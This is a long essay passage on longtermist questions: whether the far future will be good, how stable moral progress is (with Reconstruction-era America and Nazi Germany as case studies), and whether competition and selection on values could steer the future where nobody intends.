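Even if only a narrow range of futures is very good, people can reach it if enough of them try. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, expects that many will. He thinks that in the long run competition selects for patience, not for the selfishness that people commonly fear. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason as anyone else to survive and gather resources first. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about what government will look like in a century will use their political influence on that rather than on winning today. Over a thousand years, influence should pass to people who cared about outcomes that far ahead.

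Christiano admits that history has not worked this way. Children do not reliably inherit their parents' values, and a charitable foundation drifts towards the values of the people it can hire. This obstacle would disappear if people could directly control the values of the next generation, as they might with intelligent machines. Christiano also thinks that most people's wishes for the distant future are decent. Wanting one's own nation to flourish, for example, is not so different from wanting people to flourish. He guesses that, by his own standards, a future built on humanity's combined long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than one built on his values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

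Crawford objects that fanatics care about the distant future too. In one of his models, people who share Christiano's values start as 1% of the population and spread at 1.5 times the rate of people who care only about the near term. A group of fanatics starts at 0.2% and spreads at 1.8 times that rate. The first group grows to just over 20% of the population and then shrinks as the fanatics take over. Crawford claims only that we can't be confident that fanatics won't spread faster.

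Altruists might also be able to claim as much of space as rivals who care only about expansion. Suppose one civilisation wants to create happy lives and its neighbour wants only to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second, and turn to creating happy lives once there is little left to claim. Its probes need to carry only some extra instructions. If these slow the probes by one part in a trillion, they will fall a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe limits how far either civilisation can go, so the faster one could not use this gap to surround the slower one, as it eventually would in an endless universe. The two would end up with similar shares, and the future could be half as good as if the altruists had everything. This requires the altruists to keep the same purpose for billions of years and to be able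 to defend what they have claimed.

Christiano thinks that altruists would be responsible for most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. How reassuring this is depends on the moral theory, because most of the value people create may still be a small part of what they could have created. If value is proportional to resources and only the altruists do any good, a 1% share gives a future worth 1% of the best possible one. If value has a low ceiling, 1% of 10^22 star systems is far more than enough to reach it, as long as the other 99% aren't used to do harm. Forethought reports that MacAskill estimates that a future in which humanity survives will be worth 5–10% of the best.

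Christiano expects much less from self-interest, but others are more hopeful. Very few people in history tried to make the whole world rich, but people trading for their own benefit did so. West (2017) adds in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* that people are generally lazy rather than evil. They cause suffering when it saves them effort, but the most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology should reduce it.

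Forethought replies that wealth and goodness may be too different for the comparison to work. People who look after themselves well have little reason to create additional happy people, and may create unhappy ones to serve them. The best experiences might also be possible only for minds so unlike ours that nobody today could seek those experiences for themselves.

### Beings with no power

Trade usually benefits both parties, but not necessarily others it affects, such as the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter for meat each day. Forethought points out that past victims of discrimination won reforms by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves, none of which chickens can do. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain, and people who never come to exist can't complain about not existing.

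West's argument is weak here because the cheap solution in factory farming was one that caused suffering. Technology may still end factory farming if it makes meat grown without animals cheaper than meat from farms. But then the animals' fate depends on prices, and for other beings, the option that causes suffering may be cheaper. A lazy society will build digital workers that can suffer if they are slightly cheaper to build than ones that can't.

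A future with a modest share of altruists goes better, because they can act for those who can't act for themselves. If treating digital workers well costs little, even a small minority of altruists could pay the workers' owners to do it. But however generous they are to other people, they will pay only if they believe the workers can suffer.

### Could the future be worse than nothing?

A future full of suffering beings that nobody protects could be worse than an empty universe. Jacy Anthis's *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) collects arguments for and against expecting a good future. Technology gives people more power to get what they want, and they seem to want good things more than bad ones. They have also reduced violence, disease and poverty. On the other hand, they have a long record of harming animals and one another, and might create suffering minds for labour, experiments,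 entertainment or revenge. Someone might also threaten to torture simulated people to extract concessions from a rival who cares about them.

Anthis scored the strength of each argument and combined these scores, along with other people's estimates, in various ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how the total varies with the method and the scores, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. Anthis warns readers to treat all such estimates with great caution.

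The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduces. This figure leaves out happiness, so it is compatible with a very good future. For example, a galaxy with a trillion happy people and a few unhappy ones contains more suffering than an empty galaxy.

Whether a future is bad overall depends partly on how heavily suffering counts. Suppose future people devote 90% of their resources to happy lives and the other 10% ends up producing equally intense suffering. If suffering and happiness count equally, the total is 90 − 10 = 80. If suffering counts nine times as much, the total is zero, and if it counts ten times as much, the total is −10. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones, so this future would probably be good.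 Some philosophers believe that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, so on their view a much smaller share of suffering would make the future bad.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) defended the optimistic side in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, arguing partly that people tend to produce good rather than bad when they get their way. Anthis thinks they left out many relevant arguments. The philosopher Derek Parfit also leaned towards thinking the future will be worth it, though Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calls Parfit's discussion brief and inconclusive.

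Optimists can add that people who create happiness on purpose will probably do so far more efficiently than others create suffering by accident. The happiness created by a small group of altruists might therefore outweigh a great deal of suffering caused by neglect. Threats are the exception, because someone who carries out a threat is trying to cause as much suffering as possible.

The argument from what people want is convincing for those who have some say in what happens, but much less so for beings that others merely find useful. Billions of chickens suffer even though few people want them to. Indifference combined with much greater power might therefore be enough to make the future's value negative, even if people were no crueler than they are today. This possibility also makes a change in values matter more. In the 80/20 example, a ten-point shift towards generous values added 6 points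 of expected value. If indifference to powerless beings lowered the value of the narrow future from 20 to −20, the same shift would add 10.

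## Is moral progress stable?

If the moral progress of recent centuries lasts, powerful people in the future are less likely to neglect everyone who can't resist them. Whether that progress lasts depends partly on what caused it. If people became more tolerant because they stopped fearing hunger, a famine could make them intolerant again. If good arguments persuaded them, those arguments will still be good during a famine, though people may be less willing to listen.

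### Security and wealth

In *Cultural Evolution*, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart traces much of the change in values since 1945 to greater security. For most of history, most people lived just above starvation. When survival is uncertain, people tend to unite behind a strong leader and against outsiders, which Inglehart calls the Authoritarian Reflex. After the Second World War, economic growth, welfare states and the absence of war between major powers allowed a generation in rich countries to grow up taking survival for granted. This generation cared more than their parents about freedom and tolerance, and less about conformity.

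The World Values Survey, which has covered more than 100 countries since 1981, shows how large the change has been. Respondents rate how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) counts answers from 1 to 4. Around 1984, according to the chart site Voronoi, a third of Dutch people, most people in Spain and Britain, and three-quarters of Americans gave such answers. Only a minority in each of the four countries does so now.

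*Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) combined acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce into a score from 0 to 1 and compared the earliest and latest surveys in 50 societies, on average 17 years apart. The score rose by more than 0.05 in 37 societies and fell by more than that in 5. It rose most where people's opportunities had improved most, as measured by life expectancy, family size, education, income and equality. Gains in democratic rights made no measurable difference. Better opportunities raised the score mainly by making people less religious. In Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, where opportunities improved least, people became more religious.

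Insecurity in childhood may make people less tolerant later in life. Berggren, Bergh and Nilsson (2026), in *Economic or political uncertainty in early life reduces later tolerance*, looked at whether Europeans strongly agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. They compared different generations in the same country, and the same generation in different countries, to separate the effect of early uncertainty from lasting national differences. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the fact that rich countries are more tolerant.

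However, values may sometimes change before the economy does. For *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* (2018), Ruck, Bentley and Lawson grouped survey respondents by the decade in which they came of age and used their answers to reconstruct a century of religious change. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2018), they reported that religion declined before the economy grew in all 109 countries they measured. Their *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* (2020) found that secular and cosmopolitan values predict later development, but development doesn't predict later values. Their method assumes that people in old age still hold roughly the values of their youth. A country can also become more secure before it becomes richer, for example by ending a war or reducing child deaths. These results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea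 that income drives values than against Inglehart's claim about security.

If security does drive tolerance, it works slowly. *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* estimates that 40 to 50 years passed between Western societies becoming secure and changes such as the legalisation of same-sex marriage. Inglehart thinks that younger people gradually replaced older ones until tolerance looked like the majority view. Conformity then began to spread tolerance instead of holding it back. This suggests that some people are tolerant mainly because their neighbours are, and may change again if the majority seems to.

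Inglehart sees the Authoritarian Reflex in recent support for xenophobic parties in rich countries. These countries have plenty of resources, so he blames inequality. The heads of large American companies earned 20 times as much as their average employee in 1965 and 354 times as much in 2012. Inglehart expects artificial intelligence to widen such gaps unless governments intervene. Voters could therefore restore security by electing governments that share the gains.

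### Reasoning, protest and institutions

Many philosophers give moral reasoning a larger role. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think that when people learn new facts about others, they notice that they have been treating similar cases differently and correct the inconsistency. Kumar and Campbell expect this kind of progress to last longer than progress through imitation or chance, because people understand the reasons for it.

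Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that the evidence for this is missing. Kumar and Campbell rely on three studies of how people judge dilemmas in which saving five people causes one other person's death. In one study, people who first judged a case of killing someone by direct physical contact were more likely to give the same rating to a case where the death was only a side effect. Kumar and Campbell infer that these people saw no morally relevant difference between the cases and made their answers consistent. But psychologists have other explanations for the result, and the dilemmas have nothing to do with accepting outsiders or treating people as equals.

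Rehren and Blunden challenge the claim that enough people reasoned their way to better views to change a whole society. Reasoning could still have been important. A few people might have worked out that slavery was wrong and then spread this view through law, prestige or social pressure. Reasoning would then have started the change, but most people would never have learned the arguments, and the view would be less durable than Kumar and Campbell hope.

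Oppressed people have also changed minds by speaking for themselves. Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) describes speaking tours by freed Africans during the British abolitionist campaign, which undermined the belief that Africans were not rational enough to have a right to liberty. The campaign also needed cheap printing, widespread literacy, free expression and a government that responded to public opinion. A regime that silences people therefore takes away their rights as well as their best means of regaining them.

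Institutions can protect a moral gain whatever caused it. A court may protect a minority that most voters dislike, and a constitution may be hard to amend even after its supporters lose power. Inglehart thinks values usually change before institutions do. For example, by 1990 people in many authoritarian countries already valued freedom and participation, and the countries where these values were strongest moved quickly to democracy once the threat of Soviet intervention was gone. But we can't infer from this how long institutions can survive without popular support.

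### How fear could reverse moral progress

Buchanan and Powell begin their theory with the water flea. Some species grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour makes a flea slower and uses energy, so it is worth growing only where there are predators.

They suggest that exclusive morality, which limits moral concern to one's own group, works in a similar way. For early humans, strangers could bring violence, disease or competition for food, but they could also be trading partners, spouses or allies. People who were hostile in dangerous conditions and friendly in safe ones would have done better than people who were always hostile. The response is a matter of degree.

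Inclusive morality, which extends concern to outsiders, is likely to spread widely and last only where people are reasonably safe from hunger, violence and disease. Safety alone doesn't guarantee it, because people also need reasons to cooperate with strangers, which markets can provide, and ways to learn about other people's lives.

People respond to the dangers they perceive, so false beliefs about danger can be enough to reverse moral progress. In the chapter "Naturalizing Moral Regression", Buchanan and Powell describe habits of mind that make such beliefs easy to spread. Children tend to assume that all members of a group share a hidden nature. People often conclude from one outsider's violence that the outsider's whole group is violent, but they don't generalise from good deeds in the same way.

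Evolution could have produced this imbalance because trusting a dangerous stranger was much more harmful than avoiding a harmless one. Suppose the first mistake is 100 times as harmful as the second. It is then better to avoid any stranger whose chance of being dangerous is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. If 2% of strangers are dangerous, someone following this rule will avoid all of them, including the 98% who are harmless.

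Leaders who profit from hostility can exploit these habits. They single out a group, call it a threat, and spread the message through trusted people such as teachers, doctors and scientists. A manual in Nazi Germany instructed teachers to teach children the Golden Rule, but to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". Nazi propagandists compared Jews to rats and bacilli, and propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches. Such comparisons arouse fear of disease and weaken sympathy. Buchanan and Powell observe that these comparisons would be unnecessary if most people didn't already think that every human being deserved some moral consideration.

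A false belief about a threat can also become true because people act on it. If one country arms against an imaginary attack, its neighbour may feel threatened and arm too. In the 1930s, the leaders of Germany, Italy and Japan believed that nations must dominate or perish, and that each needed to control its own raw materials. By acting on these beliefs, they created a world much more like the one they had imagined. Their democratic opponents then used dehumanising propaganda too, and bombed civilians in German and Japanese cities.

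The supposed threat can come from inside a society. Eugenicists in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries believed that people with bad genes caused crime and poverty and were having so many children that civilisation might collapse. Many argued that governments could override individual rights in this emergency, as they might during a plague.

### Evidence and critics

Buchanan and Powell point out that opposition to slavery and cruelty to animals became widespread only after about 1750, roughly when Britain and its neighbours began to grow much more productive. Xenophobia tends to increase in severe recessions. Epidemics can make people support harsh policies towards foreigners even in countries far from the outbreak. PsyPost's *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures with conservatives most affected* reports that the psychologist Lucian Conway found a link in the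 World Values Survey between authoritarian attitudes and threats such as a lack of food or medicine.

They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger rejects the offer. People from societies with developed markets tend to offer fairer divisions. This shows that how people treat strangers varies with their society, but fairness towards a possible trading partner differs from concern for someone with nothing to trade.

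Most of this evidence is correlational, and prosperity can coexist with cruelty. Britain's slave trade peaked in the eighteenth century, while the country was growing richer. Buchanan and Powell can accept this, since they claim only that good conditions are necessary for widespread inclusive morality.

A more serious difficulty is that the theory covers imagined threats as well as real ones. People who persecute a minority nearly always describe it as dangerous. If they do so only after deciding to take its land, the supposed danger is an excuse, not a cause. To test the theory, we would need to measure fear before the persecution began. Buchanan and Powell reply that a single observation need not refute a theory, and that theirs connects many facts about regress. They do not claim to explain every case of regress or to give conditions that always produce it. These limits make the theory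 more plausible but less useful for predicting when regress will happen.

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, objects that, on this theory, the poor and violent societies that most need inclusive morality are the least able to develop it. He recommends institutions that produce good behaviour without requiring people to care more about strangers. Rivalry between groups might also do little harm if the groups were, for example, supporters of different football clubs. Sauer's proposal would make progress less dependent on people's feelings, but people would still have to create and run the institutions.

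Brownstein and Kelly (2019), reviewing *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, praise the book's theory but think it gives too much weight to explicit reasoning. In their view, norms and informal institutions that evolved over thousands of generations made possible rapid successes such as abolitionism. They also worry that the large markets and states that help inclusive values spread may weaken families and local communities, which people need to live well. If so, progress in one part of morality could come with regress in another.

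### Losing a norm without fear

Regress can also start without fear, when people stop treating a kind of conduct as a moral issue, which philosophers call de-moralization. This is often progress, as when people stopped condemning masturbation. But people can also abandon a norm that protects someone. Slavery had largely disappeared from England by about 1200, yet English colonists in the seventeenth century enslaved Africans on a vast scale because sugar and tobacco were profitable.

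One way to distinguish these cases is contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of rules that allowed it. Nobody has a strong objection to a rule that permits masturbation, whereas enslaved people have an overwhelming objection to one that permits slavery. De-moralization is therefore regressive when the people who lose a norm's protection could reasonably reject the change. The test is harder to apply to animals, which can't accept or reject rules, though someone might object on their behalf.

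When a norm disappears, people may also lose the understanding behind it. Those who remember why it mattered die, and their grandchildren grow up thinking the new practice is normal. A moral realist can describe this as a loss of moral knowledge. An antirealist can say that people have become worse at noticing harms they would care about on reflection. In either case, people may not realise they have lost anything. They are more likely to recover it if they can learn what earlier generations understood from books, laws or surviving victims.

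### Does history favour improvement?

Sauer is more optimistic. In *Moral Teleology*, he argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement. This bias makes improvement more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and it doesn't lead every society to the same perfect end state.

Several mechanisms could produce this bias. Larger societies bring more people into cooperation, eventually on fairer terms. People who try new ways of living show others that an oppressive norm isn't necessary. Scientists disprove false beliefs about differences between groups, and social movements demand equal rights. Institutions then preserve these gains across generations.

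These mechanisms can also do harm. Large empires enslaved the people they conquered, many scientists supported eugenics, and Nazism was a social movement. Anyone defending a bias towards improvement must show that the mechanisms help more often than they harm, or that their good results last longer than their bad ones.

A simple model shows why recovery matters as much as loss. Imagine that a society with some moral gain has a 5% chance of losing it in each generation, and that a society without it has a 25% chance of recovering it. Over a very long period, the society will have the gain for

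0.25 / (0.05 + 0.25) = 83% of the time,

and each loss will last four generations on average. If the chance of recovery is only 1%, the share falls to 0.01 / 0.06, or 17%, and an average loss lasts 100 generations. Buchanan and Powell's theory mainly concerns the chance of loss, while Emerson's slogan is about recovery. Moral gains could therefore be easy to lose, as the theory implies, and still be present most of the time.

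Nobody knows the real probabilities, but two famous reversals show what recovery has depended on.

### Black Americans' rights after Reconstruction

During Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, the United States tried to make formerly enslaved people equal citizens. The Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution abolished slavery in 1865. The Fourteenth guaranteed equal protection of the laws in 1868, and the Fifteenth banned racial restrictions on voting in 1870. Around 2,000 Black men held public office during these years, including two US senators.

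Many white Southerners responded with violence. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups murdered Black voters and officials. At Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, a white militia killed dozens of Black men, many of whom had already surrendered. A financial crisis began the same year, and Northern voters lost interest in the South. In 1877 President Hayes withdrew the federal troops protecting the last Republican state governments there.

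After federal troops withdrew in 1877, Southern states took away Black people's rights in stages. Mississippi adopted a constitution in 1890 that used a poll tax and a literacy test to stop Black people from voting, and other states copied it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The Supreme Court approved segregation in 1896. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 restored the vote throughout the South, 88 years after the troops withdrew. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% within three years.

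Slavery itself did not return, although Southern states leased prisoners, most of them Black, to private employers who treated them brutally.

Some of this fits Buchanan and Powell's theory. White politicians and newspapers described Black men as a danger to white women and to civilisation. As Buchanan and Powell note, opponents of civil rights in the 1950s and 1960s blamed "outside agitators". But most white Southerners had never accepted racial equality, so they had little inclusive morality to lose to fear. They also wanted cheap labour and political power. Northerners had supported equality more, at least in law, but gave up enforcing it largely because they were tired of the conflict, worried about the economy, or prejudiced themselves. Few had reason to think Black Southerners threatened them.

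The case also shows the limits of institutions. The amendments remained in the Constitution throughout, but the officials and judges who should have enforced them often shared the prejudices that the amendments were meant to restrain. Still, the amendments made recovery easier. Lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, used the Fourteenth Amendment to win the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, and Congress relied on the Fifteenth to pass the Voting Rights Act.

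Black Americans won much of the progress on civil rights themselves. About six million moved out of the South between 1910 and 1970, many to cities where they could vote. Others organised boycotts and marches, and television viewers across the country saw the police attack the protesters. The campaign succeeded during the long rise in security after the Second World War, as Inglehart's theory predicts. But without the campaign, greater security would not have been enough to win Black Mississippians the vote.

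### Germany from Weimar to Nazism

Germany lost its moral gains much faster. Jews had held equal legal rights throughout the country since 1871, and the Weimar constitution of 1919 promised equality to all citizens, including women. In 1928 the Nazi Party won only 2.6% of the vote. The Great Depression then left about six million Germans unemployed, and the party's share rose to 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. It fell to 33.1% that November, but conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor in January 1933, believing they could control him.

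Within two months of taking office, Hitler's government had suspended civil liberties and gained the power to make laws without parliament. It dismissed most Jewish civil servants in 1933 and took away Jews' citizenship in 1935. It forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people under a eugenic law. During the war, the Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people. The regime lasted twelve years and ended when Allied armies conquered Germany in May 1945.

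The timing suggests that insecurity mattered. The Nazi vote grew fourteenfold in four years, far too quickly for a new generation to have replaced an old one. Jews made up less than 1% of the population and threatened nobody, which fits the claim that a false belief about a threat can be enough. However, unemployed Germans were more likely to turn to the Communists than to the Nazis. Unemployment in the United States also reached about a quarter of the workforce, but American democracy survived. Insecurity made the Nazis' rise more likely, but the outcome also depended on German politics and on the decisions of a few men around Hindenburg.

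Germany lost its moral gains without most Germans first having to abandon their values. Most never voted for the Nazis in a free election, and many who did had reasons other than antisemitism. After the Nazis took power, they spread their values through schools, newspapers and the civil service, so institutions that might have protected earlier progress helped to destroy it.

The Nazi regime lasted only twelve years, which fits Sauer's slogan, but his mechanisms did not end it. The Nazis killed, imprisoned or drove out most of the people who might have campaigned against them, and German attempts to overthrow Hitler failed. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule, and the largest of them belonged to the Soviet Union, another dictatorship.

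Values recovered more slowly than institutions. In American surveys of occupied Germany, about half of respondents still said that Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. West Germany adopted a democratic constitution in 1949, and support for democracy grew over the following decades as the country became rich. Other losses lasted longer. East Germans lived under a communist dictatorship until 1989, and West Germany kept the Nazis' harsher version of the law against homosexuality until 1969.

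In both countries, recovery depended on people the regime did not control. Black Southerners could move north, vote there and appeal to the federal government. Germany had enemies strong enough to defeat it. If similar regress happened everywhere at once, or under a government with no rivals, its victims would have nowhere to go and nobody outside to help them. The chance of recovery in each generation might then be closer to 1% than to 25%.

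## Can competition carry values where nobody wants them to go?

The Allies ended Nazi rule because they had more soldiers, factories and oil, not because they persuaded Germans that it was wrong. Values can spread without anyone being persuaded if they help the people who hold them win wars, grow rich or raise many children. This is selection on values, and it resembles natural selection, in which a trait becomes common because the animals that have it leave more offspring.

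In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the book's list of ways one culture can outcompete another: it can conquer its neighbours, attract immigrants, cope better in a new environment, or have more children. None of these makes a culture's values morally superior, as MacAskill says of higher fertility and faster growth.

If selection decides which values last, nobody controls the outcome, and what people value today matters little in the long run. A more generous generation might treat its own members better, but its values would later disappear if they put the people who held them at a disadvantage.

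### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition makes the world develop in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still be good. A compromise between powerful groups doesn't count, even if it leaves all of them partly dissatisfied, and neither does competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election.

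We should judge the outcome of competition by what people would have chosen before it began. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that whoever lives in an evolutionary future will probably approve of it, because many systems work better when the people in them want them to be that way. The hindsight problem therefore arises again, since the winners' approval is weak evidence about whether we should want them to win.

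Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farming feeds more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because although individual families may have made sensible decisions to plant crops, no one could decide whether the whole world should farm.

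Assadi admits that we have no record of what people at the time wanted, so this account is plausible but unproven. Farming also did not fix the future, since industry later transformed farming societies. Assadi describes two ways the effects of competition could last longer. If technology eventually stops improving, the same practices might stay advantageous indefinitely. Competition might also change what people value, so that even if they later gained control of their future, they would choose it according to the changed values.

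Recent history seems to be evidence against this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would make them more competitive. Assadi thinks this freedom to make uncompetitive choices may be temporary. People today have far more wealth than they need, so they can make such choices and still survive. Technology also changes too quickly for any one set of practices to drive out the others. If growth slows, both protections against competition will weaken.

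### Minds adapted to work

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution can be trusted to keep producing better forms of life. If people could copy their minds onto computers, a copied mind could pay a specialist program to do its arithmetic, then others to write its letters and make its decisions. Minds that kept doing these things themselves would be less efficient and would gradually lose out. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society of programs, none of them conscious, so nobody would enjoy its wealth.

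In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but lose everything that makes life enjoyable. People like music, jokes and friendship because those tastes helped their ancestors reproduce. In a different economy, the most successful minds might be those that want only to do repetitive work without a break.

Some apparently useless traits survive because they advertise other qualities. A peacock's tail, for example, shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. Art and humour might survive for the same reason, but Bostrom doubts we can count on this. Many displays exist to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying don't need mates. Inspectors might also check a mind's abilities directly, just as lenders look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. And some displays are worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige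 by destroying their own property.

Bostrom gives three reasons why private spending by people who value consciousness and play may not be enough to preserve them. More efficient rivals could steal these people's property, or influence governments to take it. Their own values, or their children's, could change. And if a million people each want conscious, playful lives to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for them. A government could respond by taxing the efficient but joyless kinds of mind and subsidising the rest, but if only one country did so, its rivals would outgrow it.

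Bostrom does not predict either scenario. Both assume that consciousness or enjoyment uses more resources than its contribution to a mind's work justifies, and nobody knows whether that is true. He allows that mental abilities may work best when combined roughly as they are in a human mind. He concludes that past progress gives us little reason for confidence, because the features that helped our ancestors may stop being useful.

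### Three conditions that could stop the competition

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which might let people choose their future.

A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Political units have grown from bands to cities to states, and if that trend continued, it would end in a single government, though no state has ever ruled the world. One country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That would be a larger jump than Britain's, whose output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%. A world government would also have to last, since competition would resume if it broke up.

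Strong coordination could achieve the same thing without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, were in danger of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves.

States find this harder because they can't easily make binding promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the disputed land, but the extra land would make it stronger, and it might then demand more. To discourage this, each country could deposit a large sum that it would lose by breaking the agreement. Advanced technology might also help them check whether promises are being kept, or help them cheat. In a 2015 contest, entrants wrote software for a mock nuclear inspection.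 The winning program looked honest to expert readers, but it could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

The third condition is a strong defensive advantage. If groups can easily defend themselves, they can live as they like without keeping up with their rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry groups of galaxies too far apart to attack each other, but this will take tens of billions of years. People would have to keep their values through competition until then.

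Assadi combines the conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Multiplying invented probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50% gives a minimum of 21%. The probabilities assume that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AI first. A 10% chance of one or the other lowers the minimum to about 19%. Both results are minimums because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition.

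Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility. But moderate confidence in each condition is enough to make the minimum probability small. If each has an 80% chance of holding when the others fail, the minimum is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The formula also assumes that if all three conditions fail, the world will go somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen, but competition might happen to produce a world that people would have liked. Assadi says in the Hear This Idea interview that he is mainly concerned with whether people can choose, so the 21% is best read as the chance that nobody controls where the world goes, not the chance of a bad future.

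If there is a 21% chance that competition will decide the outcome whatever people value today, the 6-point gain in the 80/20 example falls to 0.79 × 6, or about 4.7. The gain could be larger if generous values also make the three conditions more likely, because people who care about foreigners and later generations may be more willing to accept limits on what their own country can do.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the possible loss of humanity's potential through competition. Assadi thinks that trying to prevent it could be futile, because the more competition shapes history, the less deliberate efforts can achieve. The attempt could also be dangerous, because a world government strong enough to stop value erosion could become a global tyranny.

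### The dream time

Hanson calls the present era the "dream time", an idea from a 2009 essay that he revisits in *dreamtime drift* (2024). Our distant ancestors lived close to subsistence, in many separate societies that changed slowly, and Hanson expects our distant descendants to do the same. People who act on harmful beliefs or values tend to die out under those conditions, but today they can live long and happy lives because wealth protects them from their mistakes. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes some of the 2009 essay's examples, including spending money on medicine that does no good and having few children when we could afford many.

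Assadi illustrates the idea with a fisherman living at subsistence, who can't be wrong for long about where the fish are. His interviewer objects that the fisherman may hold false beliefs about other things. Assadi replies that strange beliefs can be useful. Some hunters in Canada used bones to divine where to look for caribou, which made their movements random and stopped the animals from learning to avoid them. But we would need to count useful and useless beliefs, not just collect striking examples, to know how closely poor people's beliefs track what helps them survive.

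The dream time ends if population again grows faster than the economy. Assadi finds it plausible that economic growth must eventually slow, because the laws of nature limit how efficiently anyone can grow food or run a computer. Biological populations might not grow enough to use up the surplus, but digital minds could multiply as fast as someone could copy them.

Since 2024 Hanson has been more worried about how culture changes during the dream time. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains his view that competition between cultures does more to make them adaptive, meaning able to sustain themselves, than changes within each culture do. Over the last few centuries, many separate cultures have merged into a few, and famine and war have become less common, so cultural changes no longer depend much on whether they help a culture survive. Hanson sees falling birth rates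 as a result. He admits in *dreamtime drift* that he had overlooked how fast cultures now change from within and how painful a return to stronger selection might be.

Hanson has recently been looking for less painful ways to drive adaptation. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless we find alternatives to mass death and fragmentation.

Critics can point out that adaptive values need not be good. Bostrom observes that if a plague killed every mammal, the plague's success would not make the outcome good. Hanson's defenders can reply that people who care about free inquiry or equality have a reason to want societies that support those values to survive. This is a good reason to worry about drift, but not to welcome whatever values replace ours.

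Societies might also correct their mistakes without collapsing first. Scientists can develop a vaccine or a better crop without waiting for a society that lacks one to collapse. People already know birth rates are low and can try to raise them, though governments that have tried have had limited success. But, as Beckstead warned, people may not recognise a change in their values as a mistake.

Low fertility is also Hanson's clearest example of a harmful trend, but it may not be drift. Bostrom explains it by a mismatch between human nature and modern conditions. People evolved a desire for sex and a love of children, which were enough to produce large families before reliable contraception. If birth rates have fallen in many countries because women have more choices and contraceptives work, the cause is a change in circumstances that those countries share. Hanson can still say that weak selection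 allows the trend to continue.

### How quickly could a high-fertility group take over?

Suppose that a group with distinctive values makes up 5% of a population. Its women have 3.0 children each, and other women have 1.6. If half the children are girls and all of them survive to have children, the group grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation while everyone else shrinks by a factor of 0.8. Out of every 100 people at the start, the numbers after five generations are

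5 × 1.5^5 = 38 in the group and 95 × 0.8^5 = 31 outside it.

After about 150 years, the group makes up 55% of the population without having persuaded anyone. The total population falls by more than a third over the first four generations and then starts to grow again.

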